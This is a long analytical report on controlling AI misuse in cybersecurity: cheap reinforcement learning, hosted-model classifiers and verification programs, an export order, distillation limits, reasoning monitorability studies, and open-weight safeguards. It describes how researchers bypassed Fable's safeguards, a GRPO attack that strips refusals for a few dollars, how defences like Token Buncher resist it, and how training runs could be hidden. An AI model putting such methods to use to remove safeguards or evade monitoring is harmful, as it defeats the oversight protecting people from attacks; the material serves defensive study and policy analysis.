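PocketRL can train a 7-billion-parameter model on one gaming graphics card. Someone who owns the card doesn't need to rent computing power, so no provider can check on them. The run takes less than eight hours and uses no more electricity than playing video games for the same time. A government would have to register ordinary graphics cards or inspect private computers to detect the run. Either measure would be far too intrusive for the few misusers it might find.

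Larger groups can hide a training run by spreading it across several locations. In conventional pretraining, processors have to exchange large amounts of data after every update, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide because a machine that generates attempts needs a recent copy of the model and sends back only text and scores. A copy of a model with 32 billion parameters is about 64 gigabytes and downloads in 17 minutes at 500 megabits per second. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is well under a megabyte.

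In 2025, Prime Intellect used processors in different places to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning. Outside contributors generated attempts at problems on their own processors, while a separate group of processors updated the model. Training continued while the new weights were being sent to contributors, so some attempts came from slightly outdated versions. The contributors were strangers, so Prime Intellect had to check that they had run the right model. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and improved on it slightly.

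INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't need a single large data centre, but weaker evidence that a secret project could work the same way. Prime Intellect recruited contributors openly. A covert group would have to either find many contributors without attracting attention or rent from many providers under different names. The machines that update the model still have to be fairly close together, and every download of the weights creates traffic that someone might notice. Spreading out a run could help a group that needs hundreds of processors and can't rent them in one place, but a group that needs only eight has no reason to do it.

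## Monitoring and restricting hosted models and training services

A company that runs a model on its own computers can read every request before answering it, no matter how cheaply the model was trained. It can't monitor someone who runs a private copy. But some people who want to do harm still use hosted models, although Premise 5 assumes they will choose private copies. The attackers that British officials described in autumn 2026 used resold access to companies' hosted models as well as open-weight models.

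### What a provider can do

Providers do most routine monitoring with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous subjects as they happen. When a classifier flags a request, the provider can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model. In June 2026, Anthropic passed flagged requests to Claude Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

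Classifiers can't determine a user's intentions, because a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. Anthropic therefore leaves a "safety margin", blocking ambiguous requests and even some that are probably harmless (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A wider margin catches more dangerous requests but also annoys more programmers. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious and the classifiers flag 500 of the 10,000. At least 499 of those flags are false alarms. That many false alarms would be intolerable if every flag led to a ban, but they are bearable if the user just gets an answer from a slightly weaker model.

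Slower checks can find patterns that aren't visible in any single request. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It has promised not to train new models on this data and to log each time an employee looks at it. A provider that finds misuse this way can close the account, but the user may already have what they wanted by then.

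A provider can also withdraw a capability from everyone at once. According to Martin, Anthropic announced in December 2026 that it would no longer let anyone use Claude to help break encryption. Moonshot could impose the same restriction on its own service, but not on the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

Most of the evidence that Fable's classifiers work comes from Anthropic. It offered outsiders rewards for finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks preventing such techniques completely is probably impossible and aims to make them slow and expensive to develop. Even so, Fable's safeguards are much stronger than those of the open-weight models AISI tested, which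 rarely refused anything.

### Fable, Mythos and the verification program

In April 2026 Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organizations that secure critical software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version, Fable 5, followed less than three months later. Mythos 5, released the same day to approved organizations, is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the same basis in November.

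Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access. Security workers who need more than Fable allows can apply for one of them, and all three include Mythos 5.2.

| Access | Who can apply | Security work it covers | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | No application needed | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting alerts | None specific to security work |
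| Defense | Organizations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Photo ID; registration details for organizations |
| Red Team | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Also professional credentials and staff background checks |
| Specialized | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids | Also an in-depth review with the US government |

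Approval covers only an organization's own systems. A firm that wants to use the model on behalf of clients has to apply again, and it can't yet sell a product that lets its customers prompt the model directly. Without these rules, a single approved firm could give any number of strangers access to the model. Approval for security work doesn't lift the biology safeguards, and life scientists have a separate program for that.

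OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders in April, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). The newsletter also describes Claude blocking a piece of security research in the morning and Anthropic approving the researcher that afternoon. Quick approval is good for defenders, but it also shows how little a basic check can establish, since a passport doesn't prove what someone intends to do. Such a check may still deter people who don't want their real name attached to a record of their requests.

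### The June 2026 export order

A government order can abruptly end access to a hosted model. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use either model. According to Fortune (2026), the ban applied to foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody.

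The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

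On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also affected, having been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

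The dispute also shows how little a provider may know about its customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check customers' nationality. Anthropic's verification program collects identity documents only from people who apply.

### Who is left out and what critics object to

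Independent researchers can get Defense Access but can't apply for the higher levels, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Anthropic's terms for customers who use Claude through Amazon. These terms restrict use to the countries and regions that Anthropic supports, so a hospital elsewhere can't get access even if it proves that it is a hospital.

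Organizations with poor security probably need the help most, but they are the least likely to meet the security requirements. Even for Defense Access, an organization has to confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys at least every seven days, and stricter rules apply from 15 December. These precautions are sensible, since a thief who stole an approved account would also get access to the model.

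Some critics object to the monitoring itself. The analyst firm Forrester warns in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" are now closely related. A company that asks Mythos to examine its unpublished code has to trust Anthropic with the code and a list of its flaws. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data on infrastructure they control while automated monitoring continues. Customers already exempt from data retention can keep their exemption for now.

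Others think restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, an unnamed security researcher describes using the best models to learn what attackers will soon be able to do. He worries that defenders without access will have less warning as Chinese models improve. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans for cutting off each other's access.

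These objections would be stronger if Anthropic had denied defenders access altogether. Many defenders can now get Mythos within days, while attackers have to wait for an open equivalent or obtain approval dishonestly. But the wait is short. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, came out about five months later, and anyone can download it without proving their identity.

### Services that sell training

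Companies also sell fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as hosted services. One is Tinker, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. InfoQ (2025) reports that it supports models as large as a 235-billion-parameter Qwen, far too big for PocketRL on a single graphics card. People training large models might find such services hard to avoid, though small models can be trained without them.

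Tinker's customers write their own training code, including the reinforcement learning algorithm and the environments, according to the online notes *Tinker*. This code sends instructions to the company's processors. In a round of GRPO, customers would ask the service for 16 attempts at a question, score them with their own grader, and return them with instructions about which to reinforce. The service would then adjust the model.

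Thinking Machines Lab can inspect the questions, the model's attempts and the numbers that determine how strongly to reinforce each attempt. These could reveal a lot about what the customer is training for. The company can't normally inspect the grader or see what happens in an environment on the customer's machine. It holds the resulting model, so it could test the model on harmful tasks before the customer downloads it.

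Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) gives the company the right "but not the obligation" to monitor customers' activity and content, by automated or manual review. The company can immediately suspend anyone who breaks its rules or endangers a third party. But customers may download certain open models with the changes they have made to them, and the company can't monitor what they do with those copies.

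Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the company's own model weights, including modified versions that people run elsewhere. It bans cyberweapons, phishing, removing safeguards for prohibited purposes, and help with biological weapons. Honest customers will presumably comply, and the policy gives the company grounds to act against others if it learns of a violation, but it doesn't provide a way to detect violations.

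Manual review can cover only a sample. A hundred updates in the PocketRL price comparison involved 12,800 attempts of up to 3,000 tokens each, or as many as 38 million tokens. At a normal reading speed, one person would need about a year of full-time work to get through that many. A classifier could process all the attempts, but it would still have to identify the purpose of the training. Normann and colleagues trained their small model to help security teams, but an attacker's training run might look identical.

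A training service could reduce this problem by using graded access. It could let anyone train a model on mathematics but ask for professional credentials from customers who want to train one to break into computers. That would affect far fewer customers than identity checks on everyone who rents a processor.

### Restrictions on distillation

Anyone who wants to train a cheaper model has reason to use the best closed models as teachers. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it had already identified large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in "authoritarian countries". Its classifiers now screen for such attempts and send the requests to Opus 4.8, so the copier learns from a weaker but still very good model.

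Providers can also hide a model's reasoning. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full chain of thought. A student model learns much less from a summary than from a full worked solution.

Price alone won't stop a company from copying a hosted model by training on its outputs. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to train its distilled models. At 5,000 tokens each, the same number of samples from Fable 5 would cost $200,000 at its launch price of $50 per million output tokens. Limits on each account's use would make such a purchase slower and easier to notice. They would be less useful against someone with a narrow purpose, because a hundred requests look like ordinary use, and a hundred worked examples changed the outcome of Ma and Anand's experiment with coloured grids.

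The safety argument against copying models is that a copy may lack the original's safeguards. If the copy's maker publishes its weights, anyone can use abilities that the original developer tried to restrict. Preventing this could lengthen the capability lag and give defenders more time. The argument applies only to abilities that open models don't have yet, because anyone can already use R1 or Kimi K3.1 Pro as a teacher.

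Companies also have a simple business reason to hide their models' reasoning, since they don't want to pay for research that helps a rival undercut them. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 costs $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. But hiding reasoning hurts safety, because customers and outside researchers can't check it for themselves.

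Safety and national rivalry are probably both real motives, and they usually justify the same restrictions, but on different targets. Criminals can download an open-weight model wherever it was made, so if safety were the only concern, an American company that copied Claude and published the result would be as worrying as a Chinese one. Anthropic's emphasis on authoritarian countries makes more sense as a concern about national rivalry.

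### Reading a model's reasoning

A provider can monitor a reasoning model's written reasoning as well as the request and the answer. Cheap training could make this reasoning less useful to monitor in two ways, though two studies from 2026 found that neither is inevitable. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final result, so the written reasoning might stop reflecting how the model reaches it. Training a model to reason more briefly, which makes it cheaper to run, might also remove the parts that a monitor needs.

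Both studies add something to a question that might sway the model, such as a hint or the user's own opinion. They then check whether a second model, the monitor, can tell from the reasoning alone that the addition changed the answer. The score is roughly the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other answers that it does not flag. A monitor that is right about 93% of each group scores about 0.87.

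Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, used GRPO to train two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on different kinds of problems. Within the first 300 steps, the average monitorability score rose by between 0.06 and 0.17 at its peak, depending on the training data. After that it improved little or fell slightly. Training on exercises in following precise instructions raised the score most. Training on hard problems gave an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. Allowing longer attempts also lowered the score.

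These gains are somewhat inflated because they compare the starting model with the best point in early training. The higher-scoring models also tended to pay more attention to the question and less to their own reasoning when they answered. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability", in which the reasoning mentions the hint but doesn't produce the answer.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested three ways of training models to reason more briefly. In tests where the user's own views were the influence, no model's score fell by more than 0.08, even when reasoning was up to 70% shorter. Misleading remarks in medical questions were harder to detect after heavy shortening. Under the tightest limit, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, one of them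 from 0.87 to 0.62.

The same study measured how well the reasoning helps another model predict answers to similar questions. The reasoning became less helpful in 11 of 15 cases, mainly because the trained models had become less consistent. In one example, a model still named blood glucose as the main factor in its diabetes predictions, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. A monitor could still spot many outside influences on such a model but would be worse at predicting what it would do next.

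The results are encouraging for providers that want cheaper models they can still monitor this way, but they provide little evidence about misuse. Neither study tested whether reasoning reveals that a user is planning a crime, and the models were small. A provider can read a hosted model's reasoning even when it hides it from customers, but when a criminal runs a downloaded model at home, nobody else can read the reasoning.

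## Safeguards for open-weight models and preparation by defenders

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies or add safeguards to them, so any measures it takes against misuse must come before release. Everyone else can prepare by fixing the weaknesses that the model would help attackers find.

### Testing the model and filtering its data

OpenAI tested gpt-oss by training it to be as dangerous as possible. Such a test protects people only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result. The result also holds only for the training methods tested, and an attacker two years later will have better methods to use on the same weights.

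A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The developer uses keyword searches or a classifier to find documents on subjects such as making viruses more dangerous, and discards them before pretraining. Cheap reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it can already sometimes do, so it should achieve little on subjects where the model never learned the basics.

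The best evidence on filtering training data comes from biology. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and other organizations pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without filtering out text about biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about these threats and did about as well on other subjects. Much of the gap in knowledge remained after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit.

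Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 28 A100-hours by the usual formula, or $55. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can stop someone with a small budget, but not how well it would work against someone with $50,000 and a good collection of papers.

Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, because detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses appears in fairly few documents, while much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

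### Token Buncher

Researchers have tried to make it harder to train away a model's refusals. Most of their defences simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful questions with example answers, then adjust the model so that this training works slowly or ruins the model. *TOKEN BUNCHER* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these defences (RepNoise, CTRAP, Booster and SEAM) against reinforcement learning instead, and all four wore off within 50 training steps.

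The attack needed no example answers. The model wrote four answers to each harmful question, a small classifier scored how harmful they were, and GRPO trained the model to favor the higher-scoring answers. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,000 questions took 50 minutes on two H200s, which costs about $3.30 at $2 per GPU-hour. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 dangerous requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 6% to 79%, while the model's accuracy on school mathematics stayed at 89%. Fine-tuning on example answers raised the harmful share to 68% at most, and the model that reached 68% fell to 49% accuracy in mathematics.

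So removing refusals with reinforcement learning may leave an attacker with a better model than the older method does. The comparison could exaggerate the difference, because training on poorly written example answers teaches a model to write poorly.

Token Buncher, the team's own defence, exploits the fact that a model learns nothing in GRPO from a group of answers with equal rewards. The defender therefore trains the model to give almost the same refusal every time. The measure of variety is entropy,

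$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the next token is $v$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when many tokens are about equally likely.

If 10% of a model's answers to harmful questions are harmful, about 34% of groups of four answers will contain at least one that the attacker can reward. If the defender reduces the rate to 0.1%, only 0.4% of groups will.

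The defender also uses GRPO, rewarding the model for lower entropy on harmful questions and for staying close to the original model on ordinary ones. Feng, Wei and colleagues first tried minimising entropy directly on a fixed set of harmful questions, but the effect didn't carry over well to other questions. After the attack, 42% of that model's answers on StrongREJECT were harmful.

Token Buncher also makes the model start writing gibberish if an attacker tries to train away its refusals. At each position in a refusal, the training target gives 99% of the probability to the expected token and spreads the other 1% at random over the rest of the vocabulary. This makes almost no difference in normal use, because the model hardly ever picks those other tokens. But when an attacker lowers the probability of the refusal, the probability of random tokens rises.

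The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The third column shows accuracy on questions that require dangerous specialist knowledge and state a malicious purpose. Before the attack, the undefended model got 15% of these right, probably because it refused so many.

| Defence | Harmful answers after attack | Dangerous knowledge after attack | School mathematics before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
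| None | 79% | 65% | 89% |
| RepNoise | 75% | 62% | 77% |
| CTRAP | 69% | 53% | 60% |
| Booster | 57% | 39% | 69% |
| SEAM | 72% | 53% | 36% |
| Token Buncher | 0.3% | 8% | 88% |

The older defences damaged the model and still failed. Token Buncher kept the share of harmful answers below 2% across three models, four reinforcement learning algorithms and two sets of requests. It also remained effective when the attacker trained for 500 steps, made the model's answers more random or rewarded varied answers.

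The defence did worse when the attacker trained on role-play and invented scenarios, with about 14% of answers harmful afterwards. Adding some of this material to the defender's own training brought the share back below 1%. But a developer can do that only before release, and attackers choose their questions afterwards. An attacker can also recover some harmful behaviour by fine-tuning on example answers before using reinforcement learning, but this makes the model less capable.

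A bigger limitation is that Token Buncher protects only against training on questions that look harmful. The defended model has to remain trainable for honest users, and reinforcement learning on school mathematics worked on it as well as before. Reinforcement learning on hacking puzzles would probably work too, because it looks much more like training on code than training on malicious questions. Cheap reinforcement learning makes this kind of training easier. The defended models had only 3 to 14 billion parameters, and unprotected copies of them are already public. Feng, Wei and colleagues warn against treating their method as a "silver bullet".

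### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. According to 杨 (2026), in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, the company wanted to limit the model's potential use in attacks as far as possible while keeping its value for defence.

KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), citing Z.ai's own documentation, reports that the model's hacking ability improved faster than Z.ai expected. On CyberGym, which tests the ability to find software flaws, it scored 84.5%, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2 and slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known flaws into attacks, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, still behind the best closed models.

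GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of this improvement came from post-training. OpenAI had found little room for improvement in gpt-oss, but here further reinforcement learning more than doubled the ExploitBench score of a model that anyone could already download. Another group could in principle have done the same to GLM-5.2 without telling anyone, though it would have needed a large budget because Z.ai, according to 杨, used tens of times as many environments for long tasks and a very long training period.

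Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), anyone can run and fine-tune the model, and its licence requires a security review only from organisations that have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer it as a service. That condition doesn't affect criminals, for whom the hardware is more of an obstacle. KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes of memory, but three processors with 80 gigabytes each could hold that much and can be rented for a total of about $6 an hour.

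The effect of the hardening is unclear because Z.ai's published scores compare GLM-5.3 with the previous model, not with an unhardened GLM-5.3. Epoch AI was still able to build a working attack on Firefox with the released model. The delay did give defenders two weeks to try the model while Z.ai could still monitor its use. A company can scan its own code in that time but can rarely fix what the scan finds.

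### Moonshot filters Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took a different approach in October, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Its hacking ability had improved along with its other skills.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the growth to security material in the general data used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and in the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

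The developer then compared the released model with a version trained on the security material. Developers rarely publish such comparisons. For each task, both versions received the source code and compiled copy of a program such as the Linux kernel, plus a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. To succeed, a model had to run its own code on the target within three attempts, with the usual protections switched on. The version trained on the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

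If all the tasks were equally hard and every attempt independent, the chance of success on one attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%, and an attacker would need about 28% more attempts per success. This is only a rough guide because real tasks differ in difficulty, but it suggests that most attacks remained possible after filtering and took slightly more attempts.

Moonshot's published comparison also doesn't show how easily someone could restore the missing skill. Reinforcement learning is well suited to restoring it, because public records of known flaws supply plenty of training tasks and a program can check whether an attack worked. A malicious fine-tuning test of the released version would be a better way to find out how easily this could be done.

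AISI later found that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks. This shows that a deliberately weakened open model can equal a closed model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer without restrictions. The result is consistent with Moonshot's claim to have reduced K3.1 Pro's ability, since the unfiltered version might have done better.

AISI's result is also consistent with Moonshot's stated rule against releasing weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted by AsiaOne. Moonshot considered the model weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. A rule like this only keeps open models behind closed ones, so when closed models become more dangerous, open models can become equally dangerous a few months later. A fixed limit on hacking ability would prevent that, but a company that adopted one might soon be unable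 to publish a competitive coding model.

### The case for open weights

The simplest way to keep a dangerous model from criminals is to withhold its weights. This protects against everyone except thieves and insiders, but only until another company releases an equally capable open-weight model. Withholding weights also gives up benefits that even critics of open release acknowledge.

AISI lists several of these benefits. A hospital or law firm can run an open model on its own machines without sending private data to the developer. It can adapt the model to its work and pays only for computing. It also doesn't have to worry that the developer will change or discontinue the model. The shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 gave customers a good reason to care about this. Researchers, including AISI's own safety researchers, need the weights to study how models work internally.

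Open weights also increase competition. Any company with enough processors can host a downloaded model, so the developer can't charge much more than the cost of running it. Small companies can build products on a strong model without asking a potential rival for permission.

Moonshot argues that open models improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody else pays attention to. Maier reports that Moonshot also thinks capability should spread gradually. Gradual release gives people time to adapt to each improvement, but it works only if they use that time. Lambert also thinks open models help balance cybersecurity, since otherwise only a few companies and their chosen customers would have the best tools.

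The controls described above differ greatly in how much they restrict legitimate users. Testing doesn't restrict them at all, and a delay of a few weeks affects them little. Filtering out material on biological weapons would inconvenience some virologists but almost nobody else. Filtering out security material is worse for the people Moonshot says it wants to help, because auditing old code takes much the same skills as attacking it. A tamper-resistance method that stopped all further training would also prevent legitimate adaptation. Token Buncher avoids this, but probably still allows training on hacking tasks.

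Licences that required users to report their activity would sacrifice privacy, and criminals would ignore them. A developer could instead give the weights only to approved researchers and companies. That would preserve most of the research and some of the private use, though a single leak could make the weights available to everyone. Restricting access would also exclude the small organisations that benefit most from a free download.

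Governments may take the choice away from developers. In October, China proposed export controls on AI technology that generates malware and restrictions on AI tools for finding flaws, according to AsiaOne. If the final rules applied to published weights, they could affect the companies that make the best open models. American restrictions alone could have much less effect, because the best American open model is further behind.

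### Early access for defenders

Strong open models will probably keep arriving, so defenders need to use the time before each one does, which AISI calls preparation time. Defenders who have the strongest closed models can look for and fix weaknesses before attackers can get similar abilities without the safeguards.

Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with selected organisations, is the main deliberate attempt to help defenders prepare. Epoch AI values the initiative at more than $100 million. The choice of organisations matters more than their number, because if the maker of a popular browser finds and repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits.

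The head start was not entirely exclusive, since GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 without causing a catastrophe, and sceptics take this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that OpenAI's safeguards worked, or that attackers needed longer to make use of the model. In any case, defenders can't count on a lead over attackers if another company sells a similar model with weak safeguards.

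The weights of GLM-5.3, which Lambert considers a match for Mythos Preview, came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 148 days after Mythos 5. Both intervals are within the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured.

The lag may overstate how long defenders have, because it measures how well models perform at release, and someone could train an existing open model further before its developer does. The base model behind GLM-5.3 had been available since June, two months before Z.ai showed what more post-training could do with it. A state with enough money could have done similar post-training during those two months, though a criminal with a $50 budget couldn't have.

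Attackers don't all switch to a new model on the day it comes out, because they first have to find enough hardware, build tools around the model and choose targets. This may delay organised groups by weeks and others by much longer.

### Whether four to seven months is enough

Finding a software flaw is only the first step in fixing it. Someone then has to confirm the flaw and report it to the software's maker, the maker has to write and test a patch, and users have to install it. By a common convention, the finder gives the maker 90 days before making the flaw public.

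Suppose the maker takes about three months to release a patch, and half of the machines still exposed install it in each month after that. The table shows how many machines remain exposed when an equally capable open model arrives.

| When defenders find the flaw | Exposed after a four-month lag | Exposed after a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 50% | 6% |
| After one month | 100% | 13% |
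| After three months | 100%, with no patch for two more months | 50% |

The monthly rate is invented, and real rates vary widely. Browsers and phones often update themselves within days, so almost all of them would be safe soon after the patch came out. Neither four months nor seven is enough for some other systems. A hospital scanner or factory controller may need an engineer and a scheduled shutdown, and some old devices will never get a patch because their makers no longer support them.

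Attackers can also learn from a published patch where the flaw was, and ExploitBench measures how well models can use that information. As models get better at this, machines whose owners are slow to install patches become easier to attack. Faster installation is the only remedy, because software makers can't keep patches secret.

AI speeds up the search for flaws more than it speeds up the rest of the work of securing software. Lambert cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Black October strained security incident responders, and he takes this as a sign that the system was working. He may be right, but giving responders a better model for finding flaws would only add to the list of flaws they have to deal with. Tools that write and test patches may help them more, as may money for the volunteers who maintain widely used free software.

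AISI reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to invest in basic security and to use AI in their defences. Basic security doesn't depend on finding each flaw in time. Multi-factor login makes stolen passwords less useful, separate networks keep an intruder from reaching everything, and offline backups let an organisation recover from ransomware. An organisation can put much of this in place within seven months, even if it runs equipment that nobody can patch.

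Encryption is a harder case. Martin mentions a public warning that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. If an open model could reproduce such a discovery, patching a single program would not fix the problem. Every system that used the weak method would have to switch to another, as would the systems it communicates with, and large organisations usually need years to do that.
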